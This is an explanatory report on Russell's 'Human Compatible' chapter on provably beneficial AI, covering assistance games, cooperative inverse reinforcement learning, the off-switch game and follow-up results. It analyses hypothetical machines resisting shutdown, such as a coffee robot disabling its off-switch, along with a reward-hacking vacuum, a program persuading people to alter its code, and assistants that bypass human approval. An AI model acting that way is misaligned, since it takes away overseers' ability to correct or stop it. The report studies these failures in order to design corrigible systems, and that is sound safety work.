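# Provably beneficial AI in Russell's Human Compatible: assistance games and the off-switch game

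## What Russell wants to prove, and what a proof can show

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is a book for general readers about the problem of control, or how people can keep power over machines that make better decisions than they do. In the last part of the book, Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a new way to design AI systems. He sets out the mathematical case for it in Chapter 8, "Provably Beneficial AI" (pages 184 to 210). Much of the mathematics comes from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he founded at Berkeley in 2016. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a fourth colleague wrote the two center papers that matter most here. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a machine has to serve a person whose preferences it does not know. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) examines whether such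 a machine has a reason to let people turn it off. In the center's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022), Russell writes that machines built on these lines are provably beneficial "under some conditions", so judging the claim largely means finding out what those conditions are.

### The standard model and the coffee robot

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People give a machine an objective, and the machine optimises it. A route planner gets a destination and a cost function to minimise. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a numerical reward to maximise. Russell (2022) notes in *If We Succeed*, an article in the journal *Daedalus*, that fields well outside AI take the same approach, with control theorists minimising cost functions and statisticians minimising loss functions.

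The weak point is writing down the objective. People seldom state what they want completely and correctly, and a machine optimises what they stated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example: if the designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, it earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. With a weak machine this is only a nuisance, because somebody can switch it off, correct the objective and try again.

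Russell argues that a more capable machine would take that remedy away. Suppose a robot's sole objective is to fetch coffee, and it is intelligent enough to foresee the results of its actions. It will work out that it fails if someone switches it off on the way. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Disabling the off-switch therefore becomes part of its plan. In his slides for *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, the robot also Tasers all the other Starbucks customers, because it judges a plan only by how likely it is to get the coffee. Almost any definite objective, including curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi, would give such a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programmed in a survival instinct.

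Russell argues that adding a prohibition to the robot's objective would not solve the problem. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested to him that the objective could be to fetch the coffee without disabling the off-switch. Russell replied that the robot could then leave the switch intact and surround it with a moat full of piranhas. He compares such prohibitions to tax law, where legislators have tried for thousands of years to close every loophole and failed. He proposes dropping the fixed objective instead.

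### Three principles

Russell puts the alternative in three principles, which he offers as guidance for designers and not as laws for a machine to obey:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of evidence about them.

Russell uses "preferences" in a very broad sense. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a whole future life in enough detail to judge it, and then saying which life is better or that neither is. Anything that could sway that choice is part of the person's preferences. He avoids the word "values" because it suggests that somebody will pick a moral code and install it. After the editor Nathan Gardels wrote an essay on that worry, Russell replied that nobody he knows in the field believes in a single universal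 set of values to put into the machine, as Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*. The machine is supposed to predict what each person prefers without adopting those preferences, as when a household robot cooks for vegetarians without becoming vegetarian.

Uncertainty about a person's preferences changes a machine's behaviour only if the machine can learn more about them. Suppose a robot gives even odds to two possibilities, that its owner Harriet values a cup of some new coffee at +6 or that she dislikes it and values it at −2. If the robot can never learn more, it will behave exactly like a standard-model machine with a fixed value of +2, the average. Russell concedes that, in general, uncertainty that nothing can resolve averages out, leaving an ordinary problem with a definite objective. If the robot can still get evidence about what Harriet wants, it may do better to wait for that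 evidence before acting. The safety argument therefore needs both the uncertainty and the flow of information from human behaviour.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Russell and his colleagues use a few standard terms to turn the principles into mathematics. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, here representing how much the human values it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the human's preferences as a parameter θ (theta), so the same outcome gets different numbers for people with different θ. A policy is a rule for what a player does in each situation. The prior is the set of probabilities the machine assigns to the possible values of θ before it has any evidence.

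Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and produces behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse, using a record of how someone acts to infer the reward function they are acting on. Russell dates his interest in it to 1997, when he and two colleagues hoped to train a simulated insect to move like a real one. They had plenty of data on how flies and cockroaches move, but didn't know what reward to train the simulation on.

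His example in the chapter is an airline booking. Robbie the robot is unsure whether Harriet prefers aisle seats or window seats. The airline assigns her a window seat, and she accepts it without looking at the seat map. Had she cared much about an aisle seat she would probably have looked, so Robbie shifts his beliefs towards indifference or a liking for windows. The rule behind the shift is Bayes' theorem:

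P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ)

Robbie multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the chance that Harriet would act as she did if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Russell gives no figures, but invented ones show how this works.

| Harriet's preference | Prior | Chance that she accepts without looking | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
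| Strongly prefers the aisle | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Roughly indifferent | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Prefers the window | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

The chances of acceptance depend on assumptions about how Harriet behaves. Russell has Robbie reason that she probably noticed which seat she had and probably was not in a hurry. If she was rushing to a meeting, her chance of accepting the seat might have been 0.9 whatever she preferred, and the booking would carry no information about her preferences. A robot that overlooked the rush would wrongly update its beliefs. The prior matters just as much, because a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever Harriet does.

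Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at the Berkeley center and summarised the book for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thinks it is extremely hard to get a model linking preferences to behaviour completely right. He says the model may not need to be perfect, because people could correct its mistakes as they appear if the machine's uncertainty keeps it open to shutdown, but he is not sure that this is enough.

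Russell reports existing theorems about IRL which guarantee that an algorithm can learn enough about someone's preferences to perform as successfully as the person it observes. The algorithm may still not have found the true reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that many different reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and two that fit everything Harriet has done so far may assign different rewards in a situation she has never faced. IRL also treats the human as acting alone while the machine observes. The Berkeley group addresses this with the assistance game, in which human and machine share the human's reward function but only the human knows it.

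### The theorem Russell hopes for

Russell sketches the kind of theorem he would eventually like to see. It would apply to a machine with certain components, connected to each other and to the environment in a certain way. Each component would have a learning algorithm that optimises an internal feedback reward, and the machine would meet a few further conditions that Russell leaves open. If all this holds, then with very high probability the machine's behaviour will be very close in value, for humans, to the best behaviour that any machine with the same computational and physical capabilities could produce.

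Russell states this in words. In symbols, let V be the value to humans of what the machine does, and V* the highest value that any machine with those capabilities could achieve. The theorem would then read

P(V ≥ V* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is a small shortfall and δ a small probability of doing worse. His main demand is that the result should hold however intelligent the components become. This is a stiff requirement, because V* rises as the machine improves. A design that served people well at one level of ability and then stood still, or turned against them, would fail.

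Russell compares the machine's behaviour with the best possible behaviour rather than the optimal, because almost certainly no computer could satisfy a theorem that promised optimal behaviour. There is good reason to believe that no physical machine could play perfect Go in a practical amount of time, and the real world is far harder than Go.

Russell includes the words "very high probability" because a machine that learns from evidence can be misled by an unlikely run of it. He imagines a machine that is learning to play roulette on somebody's behalf and sees the ball land on zero forty times in a row. It would reasonably conclude that someone had rigged the table, and bet accordingly. But a fair wheel with 37 pockets could also produce that run, with a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10⁶², and the machine would then be wrong.

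Russell sometimes states a weaker goal than the theorem in Chapter 8, which requires the machine to do nearly all the good it can. In talk slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) published, the "desired theorem" is that the human is provably better off with the robot. In *If We Succeed*, he reports a still weaker result as established, that under certain assumptions about the prior, a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to humans. A robot that never moves also has non-negative value, but it would fall far short of the Chapter 8 theorem. The phrase "provably beneficial" could therefore refer to any of these three claims.

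### When a proof is worth having

According to Russell, a proof only brings out what its premises already contain, whether the theorem is 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 or Fermat's Last Theorem. This does no harm in pure mathematics, because mathematicians define the objects they reason about. But a proof about AI systems has to start from premises that are true of actual machines and people, or it will be about an imaginary world.

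Russell thinks AI researchers can learn from how engineers reason about imaginary worlds. A structural engineer may begin by assuming that a beam is rigid, though no such beam exists. If the calculated forces would bend a real steel beam only slightly, the answer still applies. But if the beam is under heavy compression, a slight bend can increase the sideways force, which bends the beam further until it collapses. The engineer then starts again with a flexible beam of known stiffness, and keeps removing false assumptions until those left are close enough to the truth. Russell's 2017 slides contain the same plan for AI: define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and move the theory gradually towards reality.

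Russell takes an example of an assumption that failed unnoticed from computer security. Cryptographers prove that a protocol keeps a password secret, and the proof holds for a purely digital process, but real computers also make noise and draw current. In a side-channel attack, an attacker recovers the password from the sound of the keyboard or from voltage changes on the power line, without breaking the code. Russell expects an equivalent in AI. Designers might prove that a program cannot overwrite its own code by digital means, but the program might still learn to persuade people to change the code for it.

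Russell therefore says that when researchers prove a system safe, they should check that the proof doesn't rely on unrealistically strong assumptions or too weak a definition of safety. When a proof fails, they should improve the design rather than add an assumption that rescues the proof. For example, if the difficulty is that a program might alter its own code, assuming that the code stays fixed would complete the proof but would not make the system any safer. Designing the system so that it has no incentive to alter critical parts of its code would deal with the danger.

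Russell accepts some assumptions because without them "we might as well go home". He assumes that the universe follows reasonably regular laws, since otherwise no machine could learn anything, and that people care what happens, since otherwise "beneficial" would have no meaning.

Russell acknowledges that the comparison with engineering is somewhat generous to AI. Builders know from long experience when the rigid-beam assumption misleads them, but AI researchers have very little experience with the assumptions behind theorems of this kind, and the chapter contains no equivalent of calculating how far the steel will bend. He calls the "provably beneficial" of his title "an aspiration rather than a promise", and thinks any such theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world is a long way off. The closing slide of *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* makes the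 bolder claim that provably beneficial AI is "possible and desirable", but the chapter describes more accurately what he and his colleagues have shown.

### The chapter's working assumptions

By Russell's own test, the results in Chapter 8 are as good as the following assumptions.

1. There is one human. Russell lets Harriet stand in for all of humanity, and leaves conflicts between people to the next chapter.
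2. There is one machine. The *CHAI Progress Report* lists the alternative among the center's research problems: several robots, independently designed, with no built-in disposition to cooperate.
3. The human is rational. Russell likens this to the rigid beam and adds that it is probably much worse. In *If We Succeed* he gives the case of a chess player who blunders and loses: a machine that took her to be perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose.
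4. Her preferences are stable. People's preferences change with experience, which raises the question of whether a machine should serve the Harriet of 2022 or the Harriet of 2035. It also gives the machine an opening to mould her preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.
5. She knows what her preferences are. In his notes to the chapter, Russell suggests that a Harriet who does not yet know them is perhaps the next case to study.
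6. The machine's prior includes the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this into the definition of their game, which opens with a random draw of θ from a prior that both players know. Outside the game nobody makes that draw, and the designers have to choose a prior broad enough to cover whatever Harriet turns out to want.

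## Setting up and solving an assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults in having a robot act on the reward function it infers by IRL. The first is that if the robot adopted Harriet's reward function as its own after watching her in the morning, it would seek coffee for itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's lead author, told the podcaster Daniel Filan that such a robot would also wash its own face, as she does in the morning. Making Harriet's reward the robot's only objective, as in Russell's first principle, easily fixes this.

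A more fundamental problem with IRL is that it assumes Harriet acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from her will probably behave differently. Making one cup of coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach coffee-making. A good teacher would explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are, and a good pupil might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. IRL doesn't account for this kind of teaching and questioning, but an assistance game allows for it by making Harriet and the robot both players.

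### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build the game from these parts:

- a set of world states s;
- a set of actions for the human (a^H) and another for the robot (a^R);
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which gives the probability of each next state;
- a set Θ of possible preference parameters θ;
- one reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which pays both players the same amount;
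- a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over starting states and preferences, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A starting state and a value of θ are first drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. Each tries to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. Because they share the reward, the human will teach and the robot will learn whenever doing so increases the expected sum, even though the definition doesn't require either.

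### The paperclip game

In the paper's worked example, which Russell also uses in Chapter 8, Harriet and Robbie each make one move. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − θ dollars. Robbie's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Harriet goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees what she made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

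Robbie gets no more evidence after forming his belief about θ, so by a theorem in the paper he should act as though θ equalled m, its average under that belief. Making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − m), making 50 of each is worth 50, and making 90 paperclips is worth 90m. He should therefore make 90 staples if m is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

But Robbie's belief depends on how Harriet chooses, and her best choice depends on how he will interpret it. One way to resolve this circularity is to start with a guess at one player's policy, then alternate between the players, finding each one's best response to the other's current policy.

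1. Suppose Harriet ignores Robbie and makes whatever is worth most to her. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 1/2.
2. If Robbie sees two staples, he concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4, and makes 90 staples. Two paperclips lead him to make 90 paperclips. If he sees one of each, he takes θ to be 1/2 and makes 50 of each.
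3. Harriet can now predict his replies and count his output along with her own, as in the table below. Two staples beat one of each only while 92(1 − θ) is greater than 51, which means while θ is below 41/92, or 44.6 cents. By symmetry she switches to two paperclips above 51/92, or 55.4 cents.
4. Robbie reconsiders. Two staples now mean that θ is between 0 and 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so he still makes 90 staples. One of each means an average of 1/2, and he still makes 50 of each. His policy has not changed, so neither player can gain by changing alone, and the pair is an equilibrium.

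| Harriet makes | Robbie replies with | Joint value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Suppose a paperclip is worth 49 cents to Harriet. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. In the equilibrium she makes one of each, worth $1.00, giving up two cents to show Robbie that she values them almost equally. He then makes goods worth $50 to her, whereas 90 staples would have been worth $45.90. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that expert demonstration is not always the human's best response to a robot that expects it. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach, which violates the assumption on which IRL rests.

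### Checking two of the book's remarks

Russell says that in this solution Robbie acts just as he would if he knew Harriet's preferences exactly, and that there is "only one equilibrium solution". Each figure below is an average over all values of θ, calculated for this report from the payoffs above.

| How the two play | Average joint value |
|---|---|
| Robbie ignores Harriet and makes 50 of each | $51.50 |
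| Harriet demonstrates naively and Robbie uses IRL | $69.00 |
| Both follow the equilibrium above | $69.27 |
| Robbie knows θ from the start | $69.28 |
| Both follow a reversed code | $68.28 |
| Harriet follows the equilibrium above and Robbie reads it in reverse | $24.80 |

The remark about Robbie's behaviour is very nearly right. With full knowledge he would stop making only staples at θ = 4/9, but Harriet keeps signalling for staples up to θ = 41/92. Between these values, and in the matching range near 5/9, he makes 90 of one kind when 50 of each would be slightly better. The two ranges cover 0.24% of the possible values of θ, and the mistake never costs more than 11 cents. The match is this close partly because Robbie has only three replies and Harriet only three signals in this example.

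The table also shows that teaching adds little here. Robbie gains a great deal by paying attention to Harriet instead of ignoring her, but her switch from naive demonstration to teaching adds only another 27 cents, or 0.4%. The game proves that teaching can help, but not how much it would help elsewhere.

The book is wrong to say that the equilibrium is unique. Suppose Harriet makes paperclips to signal that she prefers staples, and Robbie knows this. If paperclips are worth little to her, she makes two and gets 90 staples back, for a total of 2θ + 90(1 − θ). This beats the 51 she gets by making one of each when θ is below 39/88, or 44.3 cents. Robbie's best reply to that policy is to keep treating paperclips as a request for staples, so neither player gains by switching alone. All six ways of matching Harriet's three actions to Robbie's three replies are equilibria. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues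 are more careful than the book, and call their solution the optimal equilibrium, not the only one.

### The coordination problem

The reversed code costs the pair only about a dollar if both of them use it. But if only one does, Harriet gets less than half of what she would get from a robot that ignored her. Two perfectly rational players who share a goal can therefore still do badly if they settle on different equilibria. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish computing the best pair of policies from solving the game, and leave to future work how two independent players arrive at matching policies.

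Hadfield-Menell told Filan that equilibria in these games should be treated "carefully". Filan had pointed out that if Harriet has a keyboard, one equilibrium is for her to type out her whole reward function and leave the rest to the robot. Hadfield-Menell agreed that such codes can carry almost unlimited information, but called them brittle, because a small mismatch between writer and reader could produce a robot that minimises what she wants. Demonstration carries less information but is more forgiving, because it relies only on people tending to do what they want, and a person's mistakes can be related to how much she loses by them. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reports the same trade-off in a game where the human has to find the best of several options by trial and error. Purely communicative strategies can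 learn as well as possible in that game, but can do arbitrarily badly if the human and the robot use different codes.

Ordinary language is a code that people already share, and Russell uses an example to explain how a robot should interpret an order given in it. Suppose that Harriet, at a petrol station in the desert, tells Robbie to fetch coffee, and the station has none. A robot that treats the order as its goal travels two hundred miles to the nearest town and returns ten days later with a dried-up cup of coffee. Russell argues that Robbie should instead treat the order as evidence about Harriet's preferences. At the least, it suggests that she prefers coffee to no coffee if everything else stays the same, but not how much money or time she would give up for it. Robbie can learn more from where she gave the order and what she left unsaid. She probably wouldn't have asked if she had believed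 there was no coffee nearby, so the order is weak evidence that she wants a ten-day expedition. Linguists call the study of such inferences pragmatics. In the assistance game, the order is a human action like the airline booking, and Robbie updates his belief about θ from it in the same way.

### One planner in place of two players

Even without the coordination problem, finding the best pair of policies can take a lot of computation. In a general cooperative game where the players have private information, each may have to reason about everything the other has seen. General algorithms for such games need time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

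Assistance games are easier because the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single imaginary planner who sees everything except θ can replace the two players. At each step the planner gives Robbie an action and gives Harriet a rule that says what to do for each value of θ. The planner then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one decision-maker acting on incomplete information about the state of the world. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible preferences, so ten world states and θ in whole cents from 0 to 100 give 1,010 hidden states, however long the game lasts. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and Robbie's current belief about θ, so neither player has to remember the full history.

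The saving is exponential, but the remaining problem can still be very hard. POMDPs are difficult to solve, and if Harriet has three actions and θ has 101 values, the planner must choose among 3¹⁰¹ possible rules for her, or about 10⁴⁸. The reduction also assumes that someone can program both players to follow the plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

They also tested teaching on a somewhat larger problem, in which a robot learns to move around a grid. A simulated human first steered the robot along a path. The robot used IRL to infer a reward function from that path, then had to collect reward by itself from a random starting square. They drew 500 reward settings at random and described the grid with either 3 or 10 features. They compared a human who maximised her own reward during the demonstration with one who chose a path for what the robot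 would learn from it. In their illustration, the first human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the second visited both good areas, so the robot learned about both. Teaching did better on all three of their measures, including the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true preferences.

A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. Teaching worked best when the robot expected an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between reward functions that have the same best path. All of these experiments used a simulated teacher that knew which algorithm the robot was running, so the results are evidence about what teaching could achieve, not about how people teach.

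### How far the games can be solved now

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings, with perhaps a dozen possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger game, set in the building game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together by placing and breaking blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 space, but the assistant cannot see the person's plan, which could be any of over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A correct action earns one point and a wrong one loses a point.

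Their program extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search requires predictions of what happens after each move and how good the move is, and here both depend on the hidden plan. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict the finished house and the person's next action, so that the search could use those predictions. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn prediction and action together, barely helped.

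They avoided the coordination problem by fixing a model of how people build and training the assistant to respond to it as well as possible, so the result depends on the model. They tried eight, and the two that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The model they chose combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. The failure of the two near-optimal models is direct evidence that building an assistant on the assumption of a rational human, which Chapter 8 makes for convenience, makes the assistant worse.

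Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with one trained more like today's chatbots, first on examples of people building and then by imitating an expert helper. With a simulated player, their assistant built 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. The imitation-trained one built 3% and saved about four actions. In a trial with human players, 16 people each built the same house alone and with three helpers. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained one and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants liked how the new assistant learned from corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

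The comparison leaves out the last stage of training a modern chatbot, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the researchers say is hard to apply to this task. The game also supplied the true reward during training, which nobody can do for human preferences in general. Still, the trial shows that a machine can play an assistance game usefully with real people when the set of possible goals is very large.

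Two papers from July 2026 give guarantees. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game that the same two players repeat over many rounds, where only the human sees each round's preference. They give efficient learning algorithms for both players and compare the total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. Over time, the players get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that benchmark. The average shortfall from the 63% shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) after T rounds, or as T^(−1/2) if the players agree on a code beforehand. With a maximum reward of 1 per round, and ignoring constants, the average shortfall after a million rounds is about 0.03 without a code and 0.001 with one.

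No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A fast general method therefore cannot guarantee coming close to the ideal pair of policies. Russell hopes for a theorem that the machine comes within a small ε of the best achievable value. Such a theorem is still possible, because he compares the machine only with others of the same computing power, and because many particular games are far easier than the worst case. The positive result also has demanding conditions: the human must follow her prescribed algorithm, the machine must see the reward after every round, and the preferences must not change in response to what the players do.

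Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games that a single round of best replies solves exactly. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two left to place, one each. One possible goal needs both at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants both at the side, but the robot gives that goal a probability of only 0.2. She places her block at the side. A robot using plain IRL reasons that this move fits either goal, so it raises the probability to only 1/3 and wrongly puts its own block on top. She can't prevent this mistake, because placing her block on top wouldn't have helped either. A robot that expects to be taught reasons that someone with the other goal would have started on top, since that move fits only that goal. It therefore infers that she wants both at the side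 and places its block there.

The method works when every goal has its own signal, the human loses nothing by signalling, and both players are perfectly rational in the limit. The paperclip game fails the first two conditions, since Harriet has only three signals for a continuous range of preferences and teaching costs her a few cents. The running time also grows in proportion to the number of goals, which would rule out listing 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge doubts raised in earlier work about whether robots should read human actions as lessons, because they may misread people who are not teaching. They reply that a robot that reads actions this way is at least more responsive to what the human does, which gives her more control over the result.

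All these results concern a single human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that serves several people with competing objectives only as a possible extension.

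## Checking whether the machine will let itself be switched off

The coffee robot disabled its off-switch because it was sure of its objective. To find out whether uncertainty removes that motive, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues made *The Off-Switch Game* about as small as an assistance game can be. Robbie has one action in mind, which is worth U to Harriet. She knows U, and he has only a belief about it. He moves first and has three choices:

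1. He acts at once, without giving Harriet a say. Disabling the off-switch is one way to do this. The result is worth U.
2. He switches himself off, which is worth 0.
3. He defers, by telling Harriet his plan and waiting. If she lets him go ahead, the result is worth U. If she switches him off, it is worth 0.

Robbie's incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of the better of the other two choices.

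In Russell's example, Robbie is thinking of booking Harriet an expensive hotel. He believes the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and switching himself off is worth 0. If he asks, a rational Harriet will accept whenever the booking's value to her is positive. That happens 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Δ is therefore 18 − 10 = 8, and Robbie asks.

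### Why deferring wins

The same reasoning works for any belief. Let p(u) be the probability density that Robbie gives to each value u. A rational Harriet lets through only the positive values, so

deferring = ∫₀^∞ u p(u) du

acting = ∫₋∞^0 u p(u) du + ∫₀^∞ u p(u) du

The two lines differ only by the integral over negative values, which cannot be above zero, so acting is never better than deferring. Switching off is never better than deferring either, because the integral over positive values cannot be below zero. In the hotel example, asking beats acting by 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average, because Harriet can reject bad bookings, and it beats switching off by 18. Δ is the smaller of these two margins, and it is above zero whenever Robbie is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

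Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Robbie learns from Harriet's answer whether U is positive, which is all he needs to know. The result holds even if he is already confident. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in which Robbie is 90% sure that Harriet wants the hotel, with the possible values of U spread evenly from −10 to +90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5.

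All this depends on Harriet's choice reflecting what the action is worth to her. Suppose instead that Robbie models her choice as random, so that she lets him go ahead with some fixed probability q. Deferring is then worth q times the average value of U, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off, so Robbie gains nothing by leaving the off-switch alone. If a coin flip decided about the hotel, for example, asking would be worth 5 and booking 10.

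Uncertainty matters just as much. If Robbie is certain that the action is worth u, and Harriet lets it go ahead with probability π, then

Δ = −(1 − π)u if u is positive, and Δ = πu if u is negative.

(The preprint mistakenly swaps these two cases.) Both expressions are at most zero, and each equals zero only if Harriet is certain to choose correctly. A machine that is certain of her preferences is therefore indifferent between deferring to her and bypassing her if she never errs, and has an incentive to bypass her if she might err.

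### Costs and mistakes

So far we have assumed that Harriet answers without error and that interrupting her does her no harm. Any loss from the interruption is subtracted from the value of deferring, so Robbie stops asking about the hotel once an interruption reduces Harriet's payoff by more than 8. In Neth's example, a loss of more than 0.5 is enough.

Harriet's mistakes matter more. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the booking is worth. She then loses a share e of the good bookings and lets through a share e of the bad ones, so deferring is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e. Robbie asks only if this is above 10, the value of acting without asking, so e must be below 8/26, or about 31%. In general, if Robbie expects the action to be good on balance, he asks only if the error rate is below B/(G + B), where G is what the good cases add to the average and B is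 what the bad cases subtract.

| Robbie's belief about the value | Acting | Deferring to a Harriet who never errs | Δ | Error rate at which he stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to +30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 10% |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

The first two beliefs have the same average, but Robbie tolerates far fewer mistakes under the second because he thinks he can do less harm.

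Robbie's choice also depends on which kind of mistake Harriet makes. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extend the result to any belief and any pattern of error. They find that five numbers determine his choice: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that Harriet decides correctly in each case. With the hotel figures, a careless Harriet who accepts half of the bad bookings lowers the value of deferring from 18 to 14, and Robbie still asks. If she is fussy and refuses half of the good ones, the value falls to 9, and he books without asking. So a machine that expects its plans to be good is quicker to bypass people who press the switch too readily than people who rarely press it.

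Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which Harriet is noisily rational. She lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. At β = 10 she wrongly refuses a booking worth 5 about 38% of the time, but one worth 30 only 5% of the time. Overall she errs on about 14% of bookings, yet asking her is still worth about 16.5. The same error rate spread evenly over all bookings would lower it to 14.4.

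If Robbie's belief is a normal distribution, or bell curve, the incentive has a compact formula:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of Robbie's belief about U, so σ measures how unsure he is. π′ is the slope of Harriet's response, how fast her chance of approving rises as U rises, and E[π′] is its average over Robbie's belief. C is the event that she overrules what he would have done by himself. The first term is the value her interventions add because she responds to U, and it grows with Robbie's uncertainty. The second is the value they would lose if they were random.

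If Harriet never errs and the belief has μ = 10, a σ of 28.9, the same spread as in the hotel example, gives Δ = 10.8 − 3.6 = 7.2. Reducing σ to 10 lowers Δ to only 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of a machine that should not defer: a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows very well what it should do, and the toddler could hardly judge whether something was wrong. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off-switch. The formula gives the same result because σ is small and the child's response has almost no slope.

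### The price of exaggerated uncertainty

A designer might try to make a robot safer by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a population of customers, each of whom gives the robot a noisy estimate of an action's value to them. When the robot treated the estimates as noisier than they were, its incentive to defer rose, but beyond a certain point it became less useful, and it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

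The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot that ignores good evidence is bad at picking which plan to propose, and in this game Harriet can veto a poor plan but cannot replace it with a better one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that oversight will probably be harder to secure as a machine's decisions become more complex.

### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

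In the original game, Harriet knows everything relevant that Robbie knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues at the Berkeley center, including Russell, dropped that assumption and found that a machine may bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In one of their examples, Harriet wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that suits one version or the other, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

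| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, Harriet refuses on version 1.0, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff is 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. This raises the average payoff to 1.75, because Harriet no longer blocks the legacy code that would have worked on version 1.0. This is the best the pair can do without talking, so in optimal play the assistant bypasses her half of the time.

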